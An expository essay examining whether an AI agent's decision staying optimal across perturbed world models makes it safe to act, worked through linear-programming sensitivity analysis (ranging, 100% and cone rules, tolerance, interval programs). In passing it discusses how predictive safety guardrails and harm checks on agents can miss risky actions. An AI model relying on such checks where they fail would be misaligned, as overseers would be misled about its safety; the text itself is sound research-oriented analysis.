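# Decision stability under model perturbation as a criterion for safe AI action

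## What is a stable decision, and why might it seem safe to act on one?

A decision based on an uncertain description of the world is stable if it remains the best choice when that description changes within stated limits. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocating resources, has long used this idea to judge how much a plan depends on estimates. In AI safety, the idea suggests letting an artificial agent act only if its choice stays the same across many altered versions of its description of the world. Otherwise the agent abstains, and instead waits, asks a person or gathers information.

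### The agent and its world model

To choose between actions, an agent needs a world model, which describes what each action would lead to. Let m be that model, and let U(a, m) be the value of action a under the agent's objective if m were true. The agent takes the action with the highest U(a, m). For a navigation app, m is a road map with traffic estimates, the actions are routes, and U is higher for shorter trips.

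In current AI research, a world model is usually one that a system has learned from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of such a model. The first condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. The second predicts the next state, the reward and any safety cost for each action the agent might take. A planner can use these predictions to simulate several sequences of actions and pick the one that scores best.

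A model of this kind is always partly wrong. It leaves things out because it is much smaller than the world, and its data come from past situations that differ from the present one. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may choose that path, and the robot may have too little time to stop. Picking the action with the highest predicted value can make matters worse, because the highest-scoring of many candidates is often one whose outcome the model predicts too favourably.

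*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong such predictions can be when language models are used as world models. The study gave seven models recorded runs of agents doing digital office tasks and household chores, and had each model predict whether the current action, or one several steps later, would be risky. A model could have respectable overall accuracy and still miss a large share of the risky cases. If 95 steps in 100 are harmless, for example, a predictor that never warns of anything is right 95 per cent of the time. Several models also got markedly worse at catching risks beyond the first step.

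### Changing the model and watching the choice

Suppose m is wrong and nobody knows exactly how. We can still describe ways it might be wrong. The perturbation set, M, is the collection of altered world models on which we check the decision. The decision is stable over M if a single action is optimal, by the agent's own objective, in every model in M.

It helps to have a measure of how badly an action can miss. The regret of action a in a model m is the gap between the best value available in m and the value of a:

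regret(a, m) = max over b of U(b, m) − U(a, m).

A decision is stable over M exactly when some action has zero regret in every model in M. This means that no other action under consideration does better in any of those models, though the action may still be bad.

The analyst chooses what goes into M, and different choices test different things. *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models* (Pannell, 1997) lists what an analyst might vary. Some items are numbers, such as the profit from an activity, the limit on a resource or a technical parameter. The analyst can also change the model's structure by adding or removing a constraint or a whole activity. This can represent a government banning a technology or a new motorway opening between two cities, which adjusting existing numbers cannot. The objective can change as well, say from maximising profit to minimising the risk of failure.

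An agent built on a language model gets much of its picture of the situation from the text it receives, so testers can also perturb that text. They can reword the instruction, reorder the options or alter an observation, and then see whether the action changes. If rewording changes the action but not the meaning of the text, the choice depended on something irrelevant. A changed observation, however, may be a good reason to change the action. For example, if the agent now reads that the road is closed, it should take another road.

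Perturbing the objective differs from all of these because it changes what "best" means. A case with an exact answer comes from Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*. Two actions each bring an object to an uncertain end point on a plane, and the cost is the squared distance from the end point to a goal g. The expected cost of the first action minus that of the second is

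κ − 2g·d,

where d is the difference between the two average end points and κ is the difference between the average squared distances of the end points from the origin. The first action is best when this quantity is zero or negative, so the goals that favour it fill one side of a straight line.

Suppose the first action ends exactly at (0, 0) and the second exactly at (4, 0). The line runs midway between them, at x = 2. With the goal at (0.5, 0), the first action stays best if the goal moves less than 1.5 in any direction. If the first action's end points instead scatter around (0, 0) with an average squared distance of 8 from it, the line shifts to x = 1 and the margin shrinks to 0.5, although the average end point is still (0, 0).

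That half-plane of goals is an example of a stability region, the set of all parameter values for which a given decision stays optimal. The decision is stable over M if M lies inside the region. For linear programs, which are planning problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, standard software reports ranges of this kind along with the solution.

### The intuitive case

Acting on a stable decision might seem safe because the errors in an agent's model matter only if they change its choice. If no error the model might plausibly contain would change the choice, the argument goes, the agent can trust it.

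Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is plausible because the size of an error is a poor measure of its importance. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the predicted consequences can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. It also proves that a model can put all its probability on next states that never occur and still give every plan its exact value. For example, a delivery robot whose model has the wrong colour for every door in the building would make a wrong prediction at each step but could still deliver its parcels on time.

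The premise also has a respectable precedent in decision theory, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won an election. Savage argued that he should buy it even without knowing who will win, because knowing would not change his decision.

Meng and colleagues make this precise for an agent that does not know the true state of its surroundings. They compare two expected costs: that of the best single action the agent can take without knowing the state, and that of an ideal agent that sees the state and chooses accordingly. The difference is the regret that ignorance makes unavoidable. It is zero exactly when one action is optimal in every state that is still possible, leaving aside states with probability zero. For two actions they also give the amount. If δ is the cost of the first action minus the cost of the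 second, which varies with the state, the unavoidable regret is

½ (E|δ| − |E δ|),

where E is the average over the possible states. Take two equally likely states in which δ is 3 and 1. The second action is cheaper in both, and the formula gives ½(2 − 2) = 0. If δ is 3 in one state and −1 in the other, the formula gives ½(2 − 1) = 0.5: the second action is still the better bet, but half the time it costs 1 more than it had to.

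So the second premise is a theorem in this setting, but the theorem alone doesn't establish the conclusion. In the work of Meng and colleagues, the true state is among those the agent still considers possible, whereas a person or program constructs a perturbation set and may leave out the true world. The argument therefore needs coverage, the condition that M contains the true world or one equivalent to it for the decision. Even with coverage, the theorem guarantees only zero regret, which means that no available alternative scores higher by the agent's objective. An action with zero regret can still do a great deal of damage, either because the objective leaves the damage out or because every available action is bad.

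Users of operations research have nevertheless drawn this conclusion for decades, with some encouragement from the literature. The university text *Sensitivity Analysis* explains that the coefficients in a planning model are rarely certain, so a planner wants to know how far they can vary before the optimal solution changes. Pannell writes that a strategy which is insensitive to changes in the parameters "allows confidence in implementing or recommending it". Higle and Wallace write in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* that most linear programming textbooks discuss the need for such an analysis, and that users take the solution as an appropriate guide when neither it nor its structure changes. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Wallace, 2000) says that users are customarily called "fairly safe" if the region of optimality is large, a claim that Wallace goes on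 to reject.

Pannell's advice is more careful than the custom. If the best strategy changes, he would have the analyst work out how much worse off the decision maker would be by keeping the original one, since the loss may be small enough that the original is still reasonable. In effect, the analyst calculates the regret before treating a change of choice as a warning.

The idea has since appeared in work on AI agents. Consistency, one of the simple rules that Zhu and colleagues use for comparison, accepts a proposed change of action when repeated predictions from the world model agree sufficiently. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) sets a more ambitious goal for robots and vehicles. Their models should help to identify what could change the action, and eventually to recognise when the evidence is too weak to act on.

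### Harm as a separate condition

Stability does not measure damage. Let H(a, m) be the harm that action a would do if m were true, and let h be a limit on harm that applies however valuable the action is to the agent. A harm check then requires H(a, m) ≤ h for every m in M. This check compares the harm from one action with a fixed limit, whereas stability compares the action's value with the values of the other actions.

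*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning with a committee of wise people. Their theories of the world all fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is harmful can go against that member. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives cannot be lower than the correct member's, so the committee can keep the true probability of harm under a limit by acting only when the most pessimistic member's estimate is under it. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, and the paper's bounds take account of how plausible each theory is. The bounds still need the true theory to have had some probability from the start, so the harm check, like the stability check, depends on whether the theories considered include the true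 one.

Other proposals set the limit differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recommends using a predictor called Scientist AI as a guardrail. The predictor would raise a warning if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm were plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes withholding a prediction if making it would raise the probability of harm too far above the baseline of staying silent. The choice of baseline matters when doing nothing is itself dangerous.

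Wang and colleagues come close to combining the two kinds of check. They call a model error "decision-critical" if correcting it would change any safety-relevant feature of the decision. These features include the selected action and the predicted safety margin, so the definition covers errors that affect the margin but not the action, which a pure stability check would miss.

A small example shows that a decision can be stable and still violate the harm bound. An agent has to keep a company's server from running out of disk space by either deleting old files or compressing them. Three world models differ in how much new data will arrive next week. The objective rewards hours of service and subtracts the cost of processor time, but lost files do not affect it. The harm bound is a loss of 10 irreplaceable files. Compressing loses none in any model. Deleting loses some unless the company has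 a backup, and the more new data arrives, the more the agent has to delete.

| New data next week | Value of deleting | Value of compressing, processor time expensive | Value of compressing, processor time cheap | Files lost by deleting, no backup | Files lost by deleting, with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 9 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Heavy | 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 0 |

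When processor time is expensive and there is a backup, deleting has the highest value in all three models, so the decision is stable. Deleting also loses nothing, so the decision is safe and the agent can go ahead.

Without the backup, the decision is stable but harmful. Deleting is still best in all three models, by the same margins as before, but in two of them it breaks the harm bound. The stability check cannot detect this difference because the backup has no effect on U. The agent need not be mistaken about anything, since it would delete the files even if all three models correctly predicted their loss.

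When processor time is cheap, compressing is best if the new data is light or ordinary, and deleting is best if it is heavy, so the best action depends on the model. We can call such a case safe if every action that is best in some model stays within the harm bound in all of them. With a backup, the decision is unstable but safe. A stability check would make the agent abstain, even though neither action can lose a file and choosing wrongly adds at most 3 points of regret.

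The remaining combination, cheap processor time and no backup, is unstable and harmful. A stability check stops the agent, which is fortunate because an agent that planned with the "heavy" model would lose 40 files. But the check stops it because two actions trade places in the ranking, not because files would be lost. The harm check is more useful here because it rules out deleting but leaves compressing, which does no damage and is at most 3 points short of the best action.

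Neither stability nor safety logically implies the other. Stability could still be good evidence of safety if decisions that are both stable and harmful were rare among those that agents actually face, or if some requirement on the perturbation set or the objective excluded them. If the aim is to avoid serious harm, under what conditions, if any, does an agent have sufficient reason to take an action because it stays optimal across many altered models?

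## How is the range over which a decision stays optimal computed?

In a linear program, the stability region has straight edges, and an analyst who has solved the program can find the nearest edges with a few divisions. A farm with two crops illustrates the calculation.

### Corners, bases and reduced costs

A farmer has 4 hectares of land and 6 weeks of labour. A hectare of wheat takes 1 week of work and earns 3 thousand dollars, while a hectare of potatoes takes 3 weeks and earns 4 thousand. With x hectares of wheat and y of potatoes, the problem is to

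maximise 3x + 4y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, a problem of finding the largest (or smallest) value of one weighted sum while other weighted sums stay within limits. The weights 3 and 4 in the sum being optimized are the objective coefficients. Textbooks call the limits 4 and 6 the right-hand sides because they appear on the right of the inequalities.

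The plans that respect every constraint fill a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). Plans with the same profit lie on a straight line, and the lines for higher profits are parallel to it and further out. The furthest line that still touches the figure meets it at a corner, or along an edge that ends in two corners, so at least one corner is always optimal. The profits at the four corners are 0, 12, 13 and 8, so the farmer should plant 3 hectares of wheat and 1 of potatoes.

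Comparing all the corners is hopeless in a problem with hundreds of constraints, because there are far too many. It is also unnecessary, since a little algebra shows whether a given corner is the best one. Let s be the land left idle and t the labour left unused. The two limits then become equations:

x + y + s = 4 and x + 3y + t = 6.

The two equations have four unknowns. Setting any two unknowns to zero leaves two equations for the other two, which form the basis. At (3, 1) the basis is {x, y}, so both crops grow and no land or labour is left over. At (4, 0) it is {x, t}, which means wheat on all the land and 2 spare weeks of labour. Some bases give impossible plans. For example, {x, s} gives x = 6 and s = −2, which would take 2 hectares more than the farmer has.

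To test the basis {x, y}, solve the two equations for x and y:

x = 3 − 1.5s + 0.5t and y = 1 + 0.5s − 0.5t.

Putting these into the profit 3x + 4y gives

profit = 13 − 2.5s − 0.5t.

Since neither s nor t can be negative, no plan can earn more than 13. The numbers 2.5 and 0.5 are reduced costs. The reduced cost of a variable outside the basis is the profit lost for each unit of it forced into the plan. Here, each hectare left idle lowers profit by 2.5, and each week of labour left unused lowers it by 0.5.

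Reduced costs apply to activities as well as to leftover resources. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12*, from a 2009 course on mathematical programming, a furniture company's best plan is to make desks and chairs but no tables. A table would earn $30, but it would use finishing and carpentry hours that bring in $35 when spent on desks and chairs. Its reduced cost is therefore $5, and tables stay out of the plan until their profit rises above $35.

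In general, write A for the table of what each activity uses, b for the limits and c for the objective coefficients. Let B be the columns of A that belong to the basis, and c_B the objective coefficients that belong to it. In a maximisation problem a basis is optimal if two conditions hold:

1. The basic solution is non-negative: B⁻¹b ≥ 0.
2. No reduced cost is negative: c_B B⁻¹A − c ≥ 0.

The ranges are easy to find because the limits b appear only in the first condition and the objective coefficients c only in the second. Changing a crop's profit therefore cannot make the plan impossible, and changing the amount of land cannot affect the reduced costs.

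### Changing one number

Finding how far a single number can move before the basis stops being optimal is called ranging. Take the profits first, and let wheat earn c₁ per hectare and potatoes c₂. The same substitution as before gives

reduced cost of idle land = (3c₁ − c₂)/2,

reduced cost of unused labour = (c₂ − c₁)/2.

Both are non-negative exactly when c₂/c₁ lies between 1 and 3, which is the stability region of the plan (3, 1). If the ratio falls below 1, a hectare of potatoes earns less than a hectare of wheat and takes more work, so the best plan is all wheat, (4, 0). If it rises above 3, potatoes earn more than wheat even per week of labour, and the best plan is all potatoes, (0, 2).

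Software usually reports the ranges one coefficient at a time. With potatoes fixed at 4, the plan stays optimal as long as wheat earns between 1.33 and 4. With wheat fixed at 3, potatoes can earn between 3 and 9. At each end of a range, the reduced cost of some variable reaches zero, and that variable would enter the plan next. For instance, the reduced cost of unused labour reaches zero when wheat earns 4, and above 4 the farmer earns more by leaving 2 weeks of labour unused.

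The ranges for the limits come from the first condition. If the farmer gets δ more hectares of land, the basis {x, y} gives

x = 3 + 1.5δ and y = 1 − 0.5δ.

Wheat would turn negative below δ = −2 and potatoes above δ = 2, so the basis stays optimal while the farm has between 2 and 6 hectares. For any number of constraints, we divide the current amount of each basic variable that the change reduces by the rate at which it falls, and the smallest result is the distance to the end of the range. With land held at 4 hectares, the range for labour is 4 to 12 weeks.

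A world model also contains the entries of A, which describe what an action uses or produces, and their ranges are harder to compute. As *Sensitivity Analysis* explains, a change in an activity outside the plan affects only that activity's reduced cost, but a change in an activity inside the plan alters the matrix B and everything computed from it. Suppose the labour needed per hectare of potatoes, in weeks, turns out to be a instead of 3. The basis {x, y} then gives y = 2/(a − 1) and x = 4 − 2/(a − 1). It stays optimal for every a of at least 1.5, but x and y change nonlinearly with a. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found the same pattern in general: within the range of one basis, the optimal value is a ratio of two polynomials in the uncertain parameter.

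### Changing several numbers at once

The range for a single coefficient applies only when the other coefficients keep their estimated values. The plan (3, 1) stays optimal if only wheat's earnings change, from 3 to 3.6, or if only potatoes' earnings change, from 4 to 3.4, because each new value is inside its range. But if both estimates are wrong in this way, the ratio of potato to wheat earnings falls to 3.4/3.6, or about 0.94, and the best plan switches to (4, 0), which earns 14.4 against 14.2 for the old plan.

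Both changes lower the reduced cost of unused labour, which starts at 0.5. Raising wheat by 0.6 lowers it by 0.3, and so does lowering potatoes by 0.6. Either change alone leaves 0.2, but together they bring the reduced cost to −0.1. On a plot of c₁ against c₂, the stability region is a slanted wedge. The two ranges are measured horizontally and vertically from the point (3, 4), and the rectangle they span extends outside the wedge.

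The 100% rule guards against this. Each change is divided by the largest change allowed in that direction when everything else stays fixed. If the resulting fractions add up to no more than 100 per cent, the basis remains optimal. Wheat may rise by at most 1 and potatoes may fall by at most 1, so the two changes use 60 per cent each. They total 120 per cent, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the basis remains optimal. Fampa and Lee (2026), in *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming*, trace the name to a 1977 textbook by Bradley, Hax and Magnanti, and find the idea in a 1973 German book by Tomas Gál.

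The rule is sufficient because reduced costs change in proportion to changes in the coefficients. Changing one coefficient by its whole range would at most bring a reduced cost to zero, so changing it by 60 per cent of that range lowers any reduced cost by at most 60 per cent. If the shares of the ranges used by all the changes add up to 100 per cent or less, no reduced cost can fall below zero. The same argument works for changes to the limits, with the amounts in the plan in place of the reduced costs.

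Staying within 100 per cent isn't necessary, however. Suppose every price doubles, so that wheat earns 6 and potatoes 8. Wheat has risen by 300 per cent of its allowed increase and potatoes by 80 per cent of theirs, a total of 380 per cent, yet doubling all the profits cannot change which plan is best. The rule adds up the changes as if their effects never offset each other, but here the rise in potatoes offsets the rise in wheat.

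An analyst who knows the basis doesn't need the 100% rule, because the two optimality conditions can settle any combination of changes exactly. But solvers typically print only the ranges, not the basis, so Fampa and Lee ask how much more those ranges can certify. Under their cone rule, a new set of limits passes if some positive multiple of it passes the 100% rule. This works because multiplying all the limits by the same positive number never makes a feasible basis infeasible. For example, doubling the farm's limits to 8 hectares and 12 weeks of labour doubles the optimal plan to 6 hectares of wheat and 2 of potatoes. The new limits fail the 100% rule, with a total of 300 per cent, but they pass the cone rule because halving them gives the original limits.

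Fampa and Lee work this out only for limits, but write that the approach for objective coefficients is similar. To apply it to the farm's profits, suppose wheat earns 4 and potatoes 5.5. The 100% rule gives 100 + 30 = 130 per cent, so it can't show that the plan (3, 1) stays optimal. Multiplying both profits by three quarters gives 3 and 4.125, which uses only 2.5 per cent of one range, so the plan is still the best.

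Fampa and Lee prove that with two constraints and finite ranges, as in the farm example, the cone rule certifies every combination of limits for which the basis stays optimal. With three or more constraints, it almost always misses some. In their experiments with three constraints and randomly generated dense bases, the cone rule captured a median of 49 per cent of the true region, measured as an angle.

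How much the cone rule adds to the 100% rule depends heavily on the problem. For random dense bases with 100 constraints, Fampa and Lee's figures imply only about 0.6 per cent more room in a typical direction. For a family of symmetric bases in which each limit depends mainly on one variable, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times as much room. Fampa and Lee caution that these bases are close to a special case in which the cone rule is exact, so the gain may come more from how they generated the bases than from symmetry. Checking a case under either rule takes time proportional to the number of constraints, so there is little reason not to try the cone rule when the 100% rule fails.

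### One percentage for all the estimates

Both rules test a particular set of changes. A planner who distrusts every estimate may prefer a single number, the largest percentage by which all the estimates can be wrong at once, in any combination, without affecting the decision. Richard Wendell developed this tolerance approach in the early 1980s, including in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* (1985).

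For the farm, let both profits be wrong by up to a fraction τ. The most dangerous combination for potatoes has wheat τ higher and potatoes τ lower. The plan survives it if

4(1 − τ) ≥ 3(1 + τ),

which means τ ≤ 1/7, or about 14 per cent. The opposite combination, with potatoes underestimated and wheat overestimated, becomes a problem only at 5/13, about 38 per cent. The tolerance is the smaller number, 1/7. At that point both crops earn 24/7, or about 3.43, and tie.

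A formula gives the same result without a search for the worst case. Each reduced cost is a sum of positive and negative terms, each a multiple of one coefficient. Dividing the reduced cost by the sum of the absolute values of those terms gives the error at which the reduced cost reaches zero. For unused labour, the reduced cost is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the absolute values add up to 3.5, so the error is 0.5/3.5 = 1/7.

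The table applies the three tests to five possible corrections of the farmer's estimates.

| Wheat, potatoes | Ratio | 100% rule | Cone rule | Tolerance of 14.3% | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3, 3.6 | 1.09 | passes (70%) | passes | passes (10%) | (3, 1) |
| 3.6, 4 | 1.11 | passes (60%) | passes | fails (20%) | (3, 1) |
| 3, 3.4 | 1.13 | passes (60%) | passes | fails (15%) | (3, 1) |
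| 4, 5.5 | 1.38 | fails (130%) | passes | fails (37.5%) | (3, 1) |
| 3.6, 3.4 | 0.94 | fails (120%) | fails | fails (20%) | (4, 0) |

The tolerance test is the strictest here because it must allow for the worst combination of errors. In the farm example, everything that passes it also passes the 100% rule. Fampa and Lee note that, in general, neither test's region contains the other's. Computing the tolerance also requires the basis, while applying the 100% rule does not.

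Knowing more about some of the estimates raises the tolerance. If the farmer has already sold the wheat at a price that guarantees 3, only the potato estimate can be wrong, and the tolerance rises from 14 to 25 per cent. *Tolerance Sensitivity Analysis* (Wendell and Chen, 2010), a review of the approach after thirty years, gives an example with four profitable activities. The tolerance is 8.47 per cent if nothing is known about the errors. It rises to 12.93 per cent if the profit of the first activity, estimated at 12, is known to lie between 11.5 and 12.5, and to 17.24 per cent if it is known to be exactly 12.

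According to the review, the main weakness of the approach is that the tolerance is often zero or close to it in problems of moderate or large size, because such problems tend to have other bases that are optimal or nearly so. Suppose the farmer could also grow barley, which needs the same land and labour as wheat and earns 2.99 per hectare. This one near-tie reduces the tolerance from 14 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, although growing barley in place of the wheat would cost the farmer only 0.03 in total.

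Wendell later dealt with this by measuring regret instead of only checking whether the optimal plan changes. For each error level τ, the method computes a limit on how much the original plan could lose. On the farm without barley, the greatest possible regret is zero for errors up to 1/7 and 7τ − 1 for errors slightly larger. If the estimates are off by up to 20 per cent, the plan (3, 1) loses at most 0.4 out of a possible 14.4. Wendell and Chen report that the calculation is easy for small errors but comes close to listing every basic solution for large ones.

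### A map of all the regions

Ranging and tolerance analysis examine parameter values around a single estimate, whereas parametric programming solves the problem in advance for all parameter values. In *Multiparametric Linear Programming*, Gal and Nedoma (1972) gave a method for finding every optimal basis and the region of parameter values in which it is optimal. These regions, now called critical regions, cover the whole space of interest without overlapping. The search starts in one region and crosses its boundaries into neighbouring regions, repeating this until it has found them all.

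The map for the farm's profits has three critical regions, with the optimal plans (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). The borders between them are where the ratio c₂/c₁ equals 1 and 3. The map for the limits also has three critical regions. Let L be the hectares of land and W the weeks of labour, with the profits back at 3 and 4.

| Condition | Basis | Best plan (wheat, potatoes) |
|---|---|---|
| W less than L | wheat, idle land | (W, 0) |
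| W between L and 3L | wheat, potatoes | ((3L − W)/2, (W − L)/2) |
| W more than 3L | potatoes, unused labour | (0, L) |

Within each region of this second map, the plan is a formula instead of a fixed pair of numbers. The formulas agree at the borders between regions. For example, the first two rows both give (L, 0) when W equals L. The best plan therefore changes without jumping as the limits change, whereas when the profits change it stays the same until it jumps by a whole hectare, from (3, 1) to (4, 0). Istace and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal amounts can be discontinuous when the objective changes, but not when the limits do. They also show that the jumps disappear if a planner accepts plans within any small fixed distance of the best value.

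Engineers use such maps to control machines and chemical plants. In model predictive control, a controller measures the state of the plant, computes the best sequence of adjustments over a short horizon, makes the first adjustment and then repeats the process. Solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) shows how to solve the problem beforehand, with the measured state as the parameter. The objective is quadratic, but the result resembles the farm's second table. It is a set of regions, each with its own linear formula for the control, and the formulas join continuously at the boundaries. In operation, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate its formula. *The explicit solution of constrained LP-based receding horizon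 control* (2000) does the same for control problems that are linear programs.

The drawback is that the map can be large, and its number of regions determines how much memory the controller needs and how long it takes to find the right region. In *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming*, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) computed maps for a distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Two numbers described the column's state, and the controller could adjust one setting. The map had 5 regions when they treated time as continuous, but 23 when they divided a one-minute horizon into ten steps, because the setting could reach its upper or lower limit in many combinations of steps.

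Brahmbhatt, Ganesh and Avraamidou (2026), in *Explicit Distributed MPC*, tested plants made of two to five interacting subsystems and found that the total number of regions grew exponentially with the number of subsystems. To save time during operation, they first search only the regions that share a face with the current one, then use a slower method if the answer lies elsewhere.

An agent's designer could in principle use this technique to draw the map over uncertain features of the world model. But explicit control is an easier problem, because its parameter is the state, which sensors measure at every step, so the controller can look up where it is on the map. The model of the plant stays fixed, and the borders are only as accurate as that model. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos had two ten-step models of the same column, both derived from the same simulation data. Each gave 23 regions, but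 the borders differed. From one starting state near a border, the control left its upper limit after 54 seconds under one model but stayed there for the full minute under the other.

### A stable basis and a stable plan

The farm's second map also shows why it matters what exactly has stayed the same. Raise the land limit from 4 to 5 hectares. That is well inside the range from 2 to 6, and the basis is still {x, y}. The best plan, however, is now (4.5, 0.5). Over the whole range the plan changes completely:

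| Land (hectares) | Wheat | Potatoes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

The furniture company's best production plan in the MIT lecture also changes while its basis stays optimal. The basis is optimal when between 16 and 24 finishing hours are available. As the hours increase across that range, the best number of desks falls from 4 to 0 and the best number of chairs rises from 0 to 16.

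For changes in the objective, the same basis gives the same plan, because the objective coefficients don't appear in the equations that determine the amounts. Wendell's 1985 paper guarantees the same solution if the objective coefficients are accurate to within the tolerance, but in general it guarantees only the same basis.

A stable basis therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan is safe to carry out. Suppose the farmer orders seed for 3 hectares of wheat and 1 of potatoes. If the farm turns out to have 5 hectares, the plan still works, but it leaves a hectare idle and forgoes a profit of 2.5. If the farm has only 3 hectares, the plan is impossible. The optimal basis doesn't change in either case.

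An agent's decision is stable only if its action stays the same. If the action is a set of amounts, such as the seed order, an unchanged basis is too weak a test when the limits are uncertain, because the amounts can still change. An unchanged basis is enough if the action is a rule, such as "grow both crops and leave no land or labour unused", and the farmer can measure the field before planting.

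## How far can such a range be trusted?

The ranges in the farm example are exact, but a real farmer would be unsure of prices, limits and labour needs all at once. Even if the objective and the form of the model are right, the ranges can then be very hard to compute, misleading or extremely narrow. Tiny errors in the data can also make an optimal plan break its constraints badly.

### When every number may be wrong

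Suppose an analyst knows only an interval for each number in a linear program. Each choice of one value from every interval gives an ordinary linear program, called a scenario, and the family of all scenarios is an interval linear program. The interval linear program is basis stable if one basis is optimal in every scenario.

On the farm, let the profits, the two limits and the labour per hectare each be wrong by up to a fraction τ. The basis {wheat, potatoes} first fails when labour may be too short to plant all the land even with wheat, the less laborious crop. It therefore stays optimal as long as

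6(1 − τ) ≥ 4(1 + τ)²,

which allows errors of up to about 13.7 per cent.

This was easy because we could see which errors do damage: less labour, more land and more work per hectare of wheat. In a larger problem, whether an error in one coefficient helps or hurts can depend on the errors in the others. *Stability of the optimal basis of a linear program under uncertainty* (Rohn, 1993) proved that checking a finite list of scenarios is enough, but the list grows exponentially with the number of constraints, from about a million entries for 10 constraints to more than 10¹⁸ for 30.

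*How to determine basis stability in interval linear programming* (Hladík, 2014) gives a method that is often fast but takes exponential time in the worst case. Probably no method is fast in every case, because the problem is co-NP-hard. To prove that a basis is not stable, it is enough to give one scenario in which it is not optimal, and a computer can check that scenario quickly. The class co-NP consists of the problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof of this kind. A fast method for any co-NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in co-NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

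Hladík's proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, deciding whether every matrix in an interval family is invertible. For any such family, Hladík forms a linear program with constraints Ax + y = 0, non-negative variables and an objective that is always zero. Every feasible plan is then optimal, so the basis x can fail only if some matrix A in the family is not invertible. A fast test for basis stability would therefore also be a fast way to check whether every matrix in the family is invertible.

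In practice, analysts use quick tests that can confirm stability but cannot always refute it. Hladík's method checks three things:

1. The equations for the basic variables must have exactly one solution in every scenario. On the farm, this would fail if wheat and potatoes could need the same labour per hectare. Hladík (2025), in *Range of optimal values in absolute value linear programming with interval data*, gives a sufficient condition due to Beeck, ρ(|A_c⁻¹|A_Δ) < 1. Here A_c holds the midpoints of the intervals, A_Δ holds the largest errors, and ρ is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue. Roughly, ρ measures how strongly the equations amplify errors in their own coefficients.
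2. The amounts in the plan must never be negative. The exact set of possible amounts is expensive to find, so the method computes a box that is certain to contain it. If the whole box is non-negative, the basis passes.
3. No reduced cost may be negative. The method puts a similar box around the possible values of an extra unit of each resource, and works out the worst reduced cost from that.

The boxes can be too large, so a stable basis can fail a test. In Hladík's example with two equations and three variables, one limit lies between 7 and 8, and the basis passes all three tests. It still passes when the upper end rises to 11. At 12 it fails because the box for one of the amounts reaches down to −0.003, but the exact minimum is 0.023, so the basis is still stable. At 13 the exact minimum is −0.028, and the basis is no longer stable.

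Modest errors can be enough to destroy stability. Hladík (2024), in *A quantified approach to stability in interval linear programming*, examined the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets nine nutritional requirements from a list of 20 foods. The solution combines wheat, liver, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. With a tolerance of 2.5 per cent on the requirements, the basis is stable if the nutrient contents are wrong by up to 1.5 per cent, but not by up to 2.5 per cent. A transport plan with three suppliers and five customers tolerated larger errors. Its basis, which fixes the routes in use, remained stable under errors of 10 per cent in demand, provided that suppliers could adjust their output by 10 per cent in response, but not under errors of 20 per cent.

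### When too many limits meet at one corner

Even when only the objective varies, it is co-NP-hard in general to check whether a given plan is optimal for every objective within the intervals (Hladík, 2012, *Complexity of necessary efficiency in interval linear programming and multiobjective linear programming*). The check is easy if the plan is a non-degenerate corner.

A corner is degenerate if one of its basic variables is zero. In two dimensions, this happens when three boundary lines pass through the same point, although two would be enough to determine it. Suppose the farmer also has 7 tonnes of fertiliser, and a hectare of wheat needs 2 tonnes while a hectare of potatoes needs 1. The plan (3, 1) uses exactly 7 tonnes, so the fertiliser line passes through the corner where the land and labour lines already cross.

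The plan is still optimal and earns 13 thousand dollars. But there are now three constraints, so a basis has three variables, and the third is zero at this corner. That third variable can be either unused fertiliser or idle land, and both bases are optimal. A solver stops at one basis and prints the ranges for that one.

| | Basis with unused fertiliser | Basis with idle land | True answer for the plan |
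|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat's earnings, with potatoes at 4 | 1.33 to 4 | 1.33 to 8 | 1.33 to 8 |
| Gain from one more hectare | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from one hectare fewer | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Land range for which the basis is optimal | 2 to 4 | 4 or more | |

If a neighbour offered to rent out a hectare for 2 thousand dollars, a farmer relying on the first printout would expect to gain 500 dollars. But the extra land is useless without more fertiliser, so the farmer would lose the whole 2 thousand. The printout shows that the land range ends at the current 4 hectares, but this warning is easy to overlook.

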